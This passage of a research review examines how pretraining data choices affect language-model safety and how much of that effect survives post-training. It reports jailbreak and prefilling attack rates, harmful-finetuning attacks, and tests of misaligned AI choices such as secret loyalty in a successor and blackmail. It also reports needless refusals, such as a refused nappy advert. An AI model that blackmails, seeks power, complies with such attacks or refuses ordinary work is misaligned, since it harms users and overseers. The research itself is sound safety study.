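| The same plus moral education | 23.0% |

Training only on safe text made the model slightly worse than training on the original data. Maini and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exposure to harmful text, as do Xu, Ju and colleagues. But the ablation reports only one result for each data mixture, so a five-point gap could be partly due to chance.

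Rewriting and refusals produced the larger improvements. The paper says that moral education helped most and lowered the rate to 20.0%, but its chart shows 23.0%, and by either figure its improvement was the smallest of the three. The refusals are much like the examples developers use in post-training, so part of the benefit may come from starting refusal training earlier and doing far more of it.

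The attack rate was about 30% when the tags were added only during instruction tuning, and about 8% when they were in the pretraining data. The 8% matches the rate for the full recipe, so some of the difference is probably due to the rewriting and refusals rather than the tags.

### Needless refusals

Maini and colleagues tested whether a model that has read billions of tokens of warnings would refuse harmless requests. On 300 requests that sound harmful but aren't, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one.

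SafeLM did worse when *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on everyday requests. It gave a helpful answer to 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for the paper's own ordinary model, and scored 13.1% against 27.4% on a test of following precise instructions. It refused to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, on the grounds that the style would be culturally inappropriate, and also refused to write an advertisement for nappies.

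These two assistants were post-trained differently, whereas Maini and colleagues kept post-training the same. SafeLM's needless refusals may therefore come from its finetuning rather than its pretraining data. The results of Sam and colleagues also suggest this, since models trained with the safety measures from earlier in pretraining complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

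### Starting at once or later

Sam and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SafeLM, asked when a developer should introduce these measures. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One received the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start. Two others received them after training on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and the fourth trained only on safe text. The researchers also repeated the experiment without tags.

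They plot the attack rates without printing the values, so the results are easiest to compare as rankings. These are the starting points that gave the safest models:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths finetuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Computer-generated attack strings | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

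Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, which agrees with the earlier ablation. SafeBeam mostly worked best with an immediate start, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. The exception is the last row, which matters most to a developer who expects determined attackers.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more from safety data once it has a general grasp of language. Their experiment doesn't isolate timing, because models that started on the safety data earlier also saw more of it. They point out that more of this data didn't consistently make a model safer, which is evidence that quantity isn't the whole explanation. But their error bars come from sampling each model's answers several times, so they don't show how much the results would change if the models were pretrained again.

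Probes of the models' activations separated safe from unsafe text best when training had included the tags from the start. But those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling, so clear separation is not enough to make a model safe. It seems to help mainly when a method like SafeBeam uses it.

Ability hardly suffered from an early start. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Start of the safety measures | 0% | 20% | 60% | Never |
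|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tests | 37.2 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| Trivia questions | 12.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| School maths | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The model trained only on safe text answered about half as many trivia questions as the one trained with rewritten text throughout. The model that started on rewritten text 60% of the way through training did no better than the safe-only model. Facts that the rewriting preserved from the flagged pages could explain the first result, but the second is harder to explain, because that model still had 240 billion tokens in which to learn those facts.

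### Unsafe answers from safe data

Li, Tang and colleagues argue that a model trained on safe data can still combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. To show this, they built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world in which invented drugs cause good or bad outcomes. One training text might say that drug B leads to heart failure, which is a useful warning about a side effect. Another might say that drug A can lower blood pressure. In this world, text is harmful only if it starts from a bad outcome and names a drug that causes it.

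They removed all text of that kind and trained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest. The model learned the fact from the warnings, and it learned how to reason from an outcome back to a drug by training on the harmless examples. After safety finetuning, it refused direct requests, but an attacker who supplied the first word of the answer got the harmful information 30.6% of the time.

| Pretraining data | First word supplied | After harmless finetuning |
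|---|---|---|
| Harmful text removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful text rewritten as a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All text about bad outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful text removed, safety judgments added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing everything about bad outcomes worked, but it lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Accuracy was 75.0% with the safety judgments, which are Li, Tang and colleagues' own method.

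Whether the remaining data was "safe" depends partly on how you define the word, since the data contained the dangerous fact all along. But the problem in the experiment is a common one, because a medical website can't warn people about an overdose without saying what causes it.

Rewriting did worse than removal in MedSafetyWorld but better in *Safety Pretraining*, and the two tests measured different things. In MedSafetyWorld, a rewritten text still names the drug, so the model gets the fact along with a warning. *Safety Pretraining* measured whether a model would go along with harmful requests in general, and for that the warning may matter more than the fact. Rewriting looks like a poor way to keep specific information out of a model but a reasonable way to influence how it responds. Rudeness is a way of responding, which favours rewriting rude forum threads, although neither study tested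 this.

### A safety judgment every hundred words

In Safety Reflection Pretraining, Li, Tang and colleagues split each document into segments of up to 100 words, breaking between sentences. A small classifier labels each segment "safe" or "unsafe", adding a category such as violence if it is unsafe, and they insert the label directly after the segment. An unsafe label comes with a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop when it labels its own output unsafe. They add the same kind of labels to the finetuning examples.

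Unlike the labels in conditional training, these judgments come after the text, so the model is trained to judge what it has just read or written. SafeLM inserts its tags at random positions, so a tag may appear before the harmful part, which is one reason SafeLM depends on SafeBeam.

The main test used 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Some attacks added computer-generated strings to harmful requests from two benchmarks, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench. Others supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The figures measure how often the model complied.

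| Where the judgments appear | Strings, DirectHarm4 | Strings, AdvBench | Opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Judgments in pretraining alone gave no protection after the model was finetuned without them, but using them only in post-training achieved more than four fifths of the full improvement on every test. Adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining successes by more than half on two of the three tests. It also raised the share of unsafe responses that the model recognised from 80.4% to 91.2%, with slightly more false alarms.

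The average score on six tests of general ability fell slightly, from 47.6% to 46.8%, and the model gave helpful answers to 96.0% of everyday requests, more than either SafeLM or the ordinary model.

Protection against finetuning attacks depends on who controls the model. After finetuning on harmful examples, the model with judgments complied with 7.0% of harmful requests, while SafeLM and the ordinary model complied with more than 75%. But Li, Tang and colleagues had mixed 30 of the original finetuning examples into the attacker's data for every model, and they prompted their own model to begin each answer with a judgment. A company that hosts a model can do both. Without these measures, the model with judgments complied with 79.5% of harmful requests, so the method offers little protection for a model that anyone can download.

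It is unclear how the method would work on threads. In a trial with smaller models, judgments every 100 words gave better protection than judgments every 200, 300 or 1,000. But even 100 words can hold several short forum comments, so a single judgment would cover both the advice about the valve and the insult that follows it. Judging each comment separately would avoid this, but it would bring back the problem of polite agreement with an insult.

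### What rewriting does to conversation

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting on real forum posts. They sampled 100,000 threads from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and took one message and one reply from each. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the pairs to be inoffensive, instructing it to keep the facts, add no opinions and preserve the messages' "colloquial flavor".

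This treatment might turn the post about the boiler into "Dripping valve? Just screw a plug in it, mine's been fine for years." Unlike the earlier rewrite, this version keeps both the poster's voice and the dangerous advice. A developer who says only that a corpus has been "rewritten for safety" could mean either kind of rewrite.

The rewriting lowered the average Perspective score from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations generated from scratch by Gemini. The rewritten messages were also about as varied as the originals, while the generated ones repeated one another's phrases roughly three times as much. That is good evidence for starting from real conversation rather than generating it, but the variety measure compares messages across the whole collection, so it doesn't show whether two people in one exchange still sound different.

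Jiang and colleagues then finetuned a small Gemini model on the rewritten pairs. It answered 92% of questions about facts from the original posts. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to identify 31% of the finetuned model's replies as machine-written, compared with 4% for the same model without the finetuning. The rewriting evidently preserved some of the human manner of the original posts. It is harder to say how much was lost, because they report no such figure for a model trained on the original posts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had also done the rewriting.

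Asking a model to preserve a writer's voice helps only partly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compares personal stories before and after rewriting by models from three providers. The rewrites had fewer first-person pronouns and longer words, and stories from Reddit changed more than recollections that were already fairly formal. Oral history transcripts changed most and lost many of their contractions. Instructions to preserve the voice reduced the changes by about a third but didn't reverse them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar shift in essays, where people who wrote with a language model used half as many pronouns. Neither study concerns training data, but forum posts rewritten by such a model would probably change in the same direction.

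Disagreement may be even harder to preserve than slang. Politely rewriting only the insult in the boiler thread would leave "calm down" as out of place as deleting the insult would. Rewriting the whole thread together could fix this, but only by softening the objection too, which would remove the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues rewrote each message together with its reply, which keeps the pair consistent, but they didn't try longer threads with several people.

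Nobody appears to have measured how rewriting or annotating harmful conversations affects a model, since the safety studies used mostly educational text. A direct test would pretrain models on the same threads in original, filtered, rewritten and annotated form, give them identical post-training, and check whether they understand slang, recognise a veiled insult and respond well to a hostile user. One clear advantage of annotation for conversation is that it leaves the speakers' own words in the corpus.

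## How much of the pretraining choice survives safety training?

To find out how much a pretraining choice matters in a finished assistant, researchers need models that differ only in their pretraining data. They then have to give every model the same post-training and run the same tests before and after it. Persistence is the share of the original difference that remains:

persistence = (A_after − B_after) / (A_before − B_before)

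A and B are the two models' scores. A value of 1 means the whole gap remained after post-training, and 0 means post-training erased it. A value above 1 means the gap grew, and a value below 0 means the models' order reversed.

The ratio can be misleading. If one model gives toxic replies 20% of the time and another 10%, and post-training cuts these rates to 6% and 3%, persistence is only 0.3, but the first model still gives toxic replies twice as often as the second. The ratio also means little when the original gap is tiny, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies noise.

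Few studies meet these requirements, mainly because pretraining is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) rejected pretraining one model on several corpora as costly and unrealistic. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues) has since done it, at about $35,000 per model.

### Good and bad examples of AI behaviour

Tice and colleagues tested documents about well-behaved AI systems as well as documents about misbehaving ones. They did not vary dialogue, so applying their results to forum threads is an extrapolation.

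Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got this text unfiltered. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, which was 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. Two more models got the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. One model's synthetic documents showed an AI behaving badly when it faced a dilemma, and the other's showed it behaving well. Both sets explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

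The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two options. In one, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and showed whether the effect carried over to new situations. These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned option:

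| Pretraining data | Situations in the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| With added good examples | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion. The bad examples had a small effect in the situations they described and none elsewhere.

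All the models then went through the same post-training, which followed the Olmo 3 recipe without its reinforcement learning. This included finetuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on roughly 260,000 pairs of answers. The researchers repeated the test with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model now chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, the filtered model 28%, the model with bad examples 21% and the model with good examples 9%.

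### Calculating persistence

Those figures give the good examples a persistence of 0.68, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The base models' prompts told them only that they were an AI, with no request for good conduct. The closest match after post-training is a system prompt that says "You are an AI assistant." With that prompt, the unfiltered model scored 41.0% and the model with good examples 12.4%, so

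persistence = (41.0 − 12.4) / (44.7 − 9.2) = 28.6 / 35.5 ≈ 0.81

With no system prompt, it is 0.61. Changing the wording of one sentence therefore changes the result from about three fifths to four fifths.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other models, using the matching prompt and the situations the documents covered. Each gap is the difference from the unfiltered model in percentage points, and a negative gap means less misaligned behaviour.

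| Change to the training data | Gap before | Gap after | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of AI removed | −13.8 | −9.6 | 0.70 |
| Good examples throughout | −35.5 | −28.6 | 0.81 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | −38.7 | −20.8 | 0.54 |
| Good examples in a short final stage | −43.8 | −26.6 | 0.61 |
| Bad examples throughout | +6.1 | −14.2 | −2.3 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | +22.5 | +5.8 | 0.26 |
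| Bad examples in a short final stage | +28.8 | +6.5 | 0.23 |

Examples added late in pretraining changed the base model more than early ones, but less of that change survived safety training. Still, adding good examples only in the short final stage improved the finished model almost as much as including them throughout, and it used about a tenth of the synthetic text. A developer who already has a base model could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining from scratch.

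Good examples persisted better than bad ones when the documents came late. This would make sense if post-training pushes every model towards good behaviour, reinforcing the good examples and counteracting the bad ones.

The negative figure for the model given bad examples throughout is the surprising reversal that Tice and colleagues linked to the 4chan results. Its exact size means little because the original gap was small. On the new situations, the gap was half a point, and the same calculation gives about −39. Still, this model finished below the unfiltered one with all four system prompts and on both sets of questions.

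### What the 0.81 leaves out

The high figure is partly due to this post-training having little effect on the behaviour tested. With the matching prompt, it improved the unfiltered model only from 44.7% to 41.0%. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in the Olmo 3 recipe mostly concern toxicity and dangerous requests, while their test concerns deception and the pursuit of power. The effect of pretraining could persist much less for toxicity, which the recipe does address.

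A model can also score low without special pretraining documents. The paper's comparison models included the finished 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, neither of which had trained on these synthetic documents. With the same prompt, they chose the misaligned option 13.0% and 13.6% of the time, close to the 12.4% of the model pretrained with good examples. Both had much more training of other kinds, so it is unclear what produced their scores.

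Differences in personality survived less well. Tice and colleagues gave the models TRAIT, the questionnaire from the junk-tweet study. The base models scored differently on traits such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences. Personality is closer than power-seeking to what a model might learn from how people treat each other on forums, so this result is a reason not to apply the 0.81 figure to conversational data.

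The study's two-option questions show which action a model picks, but not what it would do over a long task. Each condition had one training run, and the error bars reflect only changes in prompt wording. The study also left out reinforcement learning, which most developers now use heavily.

### Persistence in experiments on conversation

Three earlier experiments on real social-media text allow the same calculation: the Reddit filters of Xu, Ju and colleagues, the 10% 4chan mixture of Li, Chen and colleagues, and the junk tweets of Xing and colleagues.

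| Comparison | Measure | Gap before | Gap after | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Reddit filters, polite finetuning | Unsafe replies | 5.3 | −0.4 | −0.08 |
| 4chan or none, general finetuning | Toxic continuations | 14.9 | −2.2 | −0.15 |
| 4chan or none, preference training | Toxic continuations | 14.9 | −16.7 | −1.12 |
| Junk or control tweets, general finetuning | Use of long texts | 51 | 19 | 0.37 |
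| Junk or control tweets, general finetuning | Science questions | 5.2 | 7.1 | 1.37 |

Later training removed or reversed the difference on the two measures of manner, but a good part of the difference on the two measures of ability remained. This is plausible, since a few thousand polite examples can teach a model how to speak but can't replace the practice it missed at reading long documents.

There is little evidence for this pattern, though. The models were small, and they were trained on the tweets after their original safety training. The first row also compares two filters, not filtered data with unfiltered data. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of *Alignment Pretraining* on forum threads, with full modern post-training and a test of how the finished assistant treats people.

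### Differences that disappear and come back

A persistence of zero right after safety training doesn't prove that the difference is gone. In the SafeLM experiment by Maini and colleagues, the gap between the ordinary and safety-pretrained models nearly vanished after safety finetuning, then returned after the maths finetuning. Someone who tested the models only between those two stages would have concluded that the pretraining data hardly mattered.

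In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on a different 500-million-token set. One set was ordinary web text, and another was safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then had the same supervised finetuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterward, they differed by only about one point in refusals, general ability and instruction following.

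The next stage was preference training on UltraFeedback, which isn't specifically about safety. Lu and colleagues measured how much of each model's refusal it removed:

erosion = refusal rate before preference training − refusal rate after it

On average, the web-text model lost 32.2 points and the safety-text model lost 24.0. The gap was widest on XSTest, a set of short unsafe requests, where the models lost 51.9 and 35.7 points respectively. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap. Lu and colleagues repeated the later stages with three random seeds, and the safety-text model's average advantage of 8.2 points was much larger than the variation between seeds.

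The advantage depended on the type of text. Mathematics, educational text and prose about how AI systems should behave gave little or no protection. The safety text also had to come last, and it stopped helping when it amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. If the effect depends on that share, a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens would need tens of billions of tokens of safety text for a similar effect. Developers have much more reason to worry about the loss of refusals, because a routine round of preference training removed many of them in both models.

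This safety text came partly from collections of toxic writing and rated answers, so it is closer to conversation than most of the material in these experiments. But it always paired the harmful content with criticism. A hostile thread includes criticism only if another poster objects.

### Is safety training only shallow?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general explanation for why safety training wears off. The paper calls it elasticity, the tendency of a finetuned model to return towards what it learned in pretraining.

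Their argument starts from data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits, so a worse fit to a dataset shows up as a longer code. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂, and a little further training disturbs it. Under their assumptions, the loss of fit Δ on each set is inversely proportional to its size:

|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

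They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker spring, which represents the smaller dataset, stretches further. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* had 550 billion tokens of ordinary training and about 4 billion of supervised finetuning. If the damage were exactly inversely proportional to the amount of data, a disturbance would damage the models' fit to the finetuning data nearly 140 times as much as their fit to the ordinary training data.

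The derivation depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main weakness. It also assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, so the order of training has no effect. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, however, the order determined whether there was any protection.

In the first of two tests, Ji and colleagues finetuned three Llama models and saved each one at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forwards) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backwards). The backwards direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that models resist alignment. The margins varied widely. On one dataset the losses were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, while on another they were 0.1719 and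 0.1721. A lower loss might also mean only that the earlier answers were easier to predict.

In the second test, they finetuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models finetuned on the most safe answers started out safest, but their safety declined fastest and levelled off below that of the others. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to seven billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining, up to three trillion tokens.

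This is good evidence that a small amount of harmful finetuning can undo a larger amount of safety training. It is weaker evidence that the models were returning to their pretraining, because the unsafe answers also directly taught them to be unsafe. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data but not its content, so their results can't show whether a model with cleaner pretraining data would return to cleaner behaviour, which a developer choosing conversations would want to know.

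Tice and colleagues came closer to testing that. They finetuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models kept roughly the same rates of misaligned choices, and the researchers saw no sign of elasticity. However, the original post-training had barely changed the unfiltered model's choices, so there was little change to reverse. The extra data also came from datasets the models had already seen. SafeLM's refusals, which came mostly from finetuning, did collapse.

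Alignment training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer, according to work by Qi and colleagues that Sam and colleagues cite. That would explain why attackers are so successful when they supply the opening of a harmful answer themselves. Tice and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024) for a related view, that post-training often suppresses unwanted behaviour without removing it.

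A model's vocabulary also seems to change little. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares base and finetuned models at the last layer, which turns internal activations into next-token probabilities. Clusters of problematic words in the base models remained after training on human feedback. The paper links this to an earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters.

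Suppression is still useful, because a model that has slurs in its vocabulary but never writes them to a user is behaving as its developer wants. Shallow training is a serious problem mainly when someone can finetune the model, supply the start of its answers or push it into situations that the training didn't cover.

### Swapping the finetuning data

Researchers can also separate the two stages, with less compute, by swapping the finetuning sets of existing base models. Itzhak and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two open models whose original instruction data is public. They finetuned each model on its own data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, where a person or model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

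Each bias score compares a neutral prompt with one that invites the bias, and each model has 32 scores. The researchers found that models' scores grouped better by base model than by finetuning data. Random seeds caused some variation, but not enough to hide this pattern. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had finetuned on two instruction datasets, one of them ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

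The base models showed little bias on the three tests for which Itzhak and colleagues print scores. On one, which measures whether believable conclusions distort judgments of logic, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. After each model's original finetuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Finetuning had a large effect, but swapping the finetuning data changed the overall pattern of bias less than swapping the base model did. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that finetuning brings out. If that is right, tests on a base model can miss a difference that matters later, and the persistence ratio can't capture it.

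OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training method as well as in their text, so the experiment shows that the base model matters but not that its pretraining data does. The experiment also used a form of finetuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters, which may give the instruction data less influence than full finetuning would. The biases it tested concern judgment, not abuse. A similar experiment on manners would take base models trained with and without forum threads and finetune each on several sets of assistant conversations.

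### Reinforcement learning and larger models

The first tests on larger models suggest that reinforcement learning can change a particular preference learned in pretraining, even when the model's output stays close to the base model's on average. So although *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning favoured the solution closest to the base model's overall output, that is not enough to expect it to preserve every preference that pretraining taught.

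In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues repeated part of the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples, another on the same amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

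On the original two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues found. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On the test of sustained concern for people's wellbeing, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three averages didn't differ significantly. Scores on nearly all the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning, even though it contained nothing about safety.

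This test is more realistic than the original, and it suggests that little of the effect persists outside the situations the documents described. It tests something slightly different, though, because the documents were added after pretraining rather than throughout it. The researchers also note that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Anthropic reports a more positive result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and they report that improvements from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning. The documents, models and tests all differ from OpenAI's, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

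Kutasov and colleagues also try to explain why an earlier Claude model behaved well in chat but sometimes resorted to blackmail when it acted as an agent. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, and they think the model fell back on its pretraining in situations that training didn't cover. This explanation fits much of the other evidence. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, a difference also survived where the safety examples didn't address the behaviour. But after polite finetuning, which did address rudeness, the difference between the two Reddit filters disappeared.

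Post-training can fill such a gap with little data. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to about 1% on tests in which the model itself faced a dilemma. Training on ten times as many tokens of filtered examples, in which the model behaved well in situations much like the tests, had reduced the rate only to 15%. OpenAI added a small share of training on beneficial traits to an otherwise standard reinforcement-learning mix and reports broad improvements in alignment.

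### When later training disagrees

The clearest case of later training overriding earlier training comes from an experiment about an invented shipping business. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading runs. In one set of documents the dispatchers followed a fair-allocation charter, and in the other they maximised profit. Every model then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice.

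When the principles conflicted in the test, the largest model usually followed its documents. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after the charter documents, and the profitable crew 92% of the time after the profit documents. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that explicitly favoured the opposite principle was enough to outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time.

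The type of later training also mattered. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control when the job training used supervised finetuning, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable crew anyway.

Most conditions in this study had one run, and choosing ships is very different from dealing with an angry user. The study also added the documents in midtraining, so manners learned from billions of forum posts might be harder to change. Still, a few percent of the millions of examples in an assistant's post-training data could easily be curt, flattering or careless. If 2% is enough to override a principle, the developer's choice of assistant conversations may matter more than its choice of forum threads,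 even though there are far more threads.

Asking the model about its principles wouldn't reveal the change. The charter models with and without the conflicting examples knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at similar rates in conversation. Similarly, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), documents taught a model to say that exploiting flaws in its training tasks was compatible with good behaviour. It maintained this under hostile questioning, but still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to exploit those flaws. To find out whether a pretraining choice has survived, a developer therefore has to test what the finished model does, preferably in situations that the safety training didn't cover.

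## How should a developer decide which conversations to keep, label or remove?

Nobody has published the full experiment on forum threads, so developers have to choose conversational data based on partial evidence. Most also reveal little about what they chose.

### What developers report removing

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives one of the more detailed recent accounts of filtering pretraining data. Reflection pretrained Beam, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, on 23.8 trillion tokens. To reduce safety risks, the company removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and sensitive personal information. The report names no filter for abusive language or weapons, but Reflection plans to add detection of individual harms.

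Meta did even less filtering for Llama 2 in 2023. It left out some websites that held a lot of personal information but didn't otherwise filter for safety. Meta said it wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and it worried that heavy cleaning could erase some demographic groups from the data. It also expected that a model trained on less filtered data would need fewer examples in safety training. Later research on filtering supports the first two reasons fairly well. Li, Chen and colleagues found something similar to the third with 4chan posts, but only in small models.

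Reflection relies on post-training to handle dangerous requests. It trained one copy of the base model for safety and another for general skills, then combined them. In Reflection's own tests, Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and helped with 81.5% of harmless ones, so it still makes many mistakes on both.

Quality filters probably did more than safety filters to determine which conversations Beam learned from. After removing duplicates, Reflection had 47 trillion tokens of general English web text, and its quality filters cut this to 6.7 trillion, 14% of the total. The filters included rules about document length, which may have removed many short threads. The published data mix has categories for web pages, code and science but none for forums or social media, so outsiders can't tell how much conversation remained.

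Quality classifiers can also misjudge a page because of its subject. Reflection tested several on a small set of pages chosen to be tricky, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open classifier, scored 0.517 (guessing scores 0.5), while Reflection's own classifier scored 0.913. The set also included other kinds of tricky pages, so the result doesn't prove that FineWeb-Edu rejects taboo subjects. Still, it gives developers good reason to check what a ready-made filter removes before using it on a forum.

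### Have the EU's training summaries helped?

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training content for each new general-purpose model they offer in Europe. The summary must list the top 10% of web domains the developer scraped, with a lower requirement for small companies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement began in August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

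When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin could find only 39 summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The number of summaries has since risen to 80, but AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists another 46 models that appear to need one but don't have it. The EU's AI Office is investigating.

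Summaries from three large developers show what outsiders can now learn about conversational data: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark. AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F.

| Model | Conversational sources disclosed | Crawled websites named | Transparency | Usefulness |
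|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | "Community" sites; ChatGPT and Codex sessions, subject to opt-outs | None | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Chats and coding sessions, where users allow it | None | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Public Facebook and Instagram posts; users' interactions with the AI | None | C | D+ |

These summaries confirm that all three companies use conversations from their own products. They don't list which forums the companies crawled, how much of the training text is conversation, or how much of it a toxicity filter removed. Even a perfect summary might omit the amount removed for toxicity, because the Commission's description of the template mentions removing illegal content but not toxic content, and most rude text is legal. The best grades went to open projects such as Apertus, which received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

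Meta says on its transparency page that it uses public posts because they help its models understand context and "behave in a way that's aligned with people's expectations". This treats social-media text as good for alignment. The tweet experiments of Xing and colleagues cast doubt on that view but don't refute it, because they added the tweets after safety training.

### Licences, lawsuits and consent

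Developers can't use every conversation they would like to. Reddit sells access to its posts, and Google and OpenAI signed agreements with it in 2024. Reddit has also sued companies for collecting posts without permission.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that a federal judge found Anthropic was bound by Reddit's user agreement. The judge sent the case back to a state court, leaving open whether Anthropic broke the agreement. A judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss another case, in which Reddit accuses SerpApi of scraping its content to sell to the AI company Perplexity, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that such lawsuits threaten the open web.

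If Reddit wins these cases, unlicensed developers may have to do without one of the largest collections of threaded discussion. They could use forums that don't object, but these may differ in how well moderators control abuse. Access therefore affects what manners a model learns, even when the developer considers only legal risk.

The people who wrote the posts also have an interest in how they are used. Someone who answered a boiler question in 2012 may have been happy to help a stranger without wanting the answer used to train a chatbot. In Europe, Meta said it would use public posts and comments from adults who didn't object, but not private WhatsApp messages (Fortune, *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta*, 2025).

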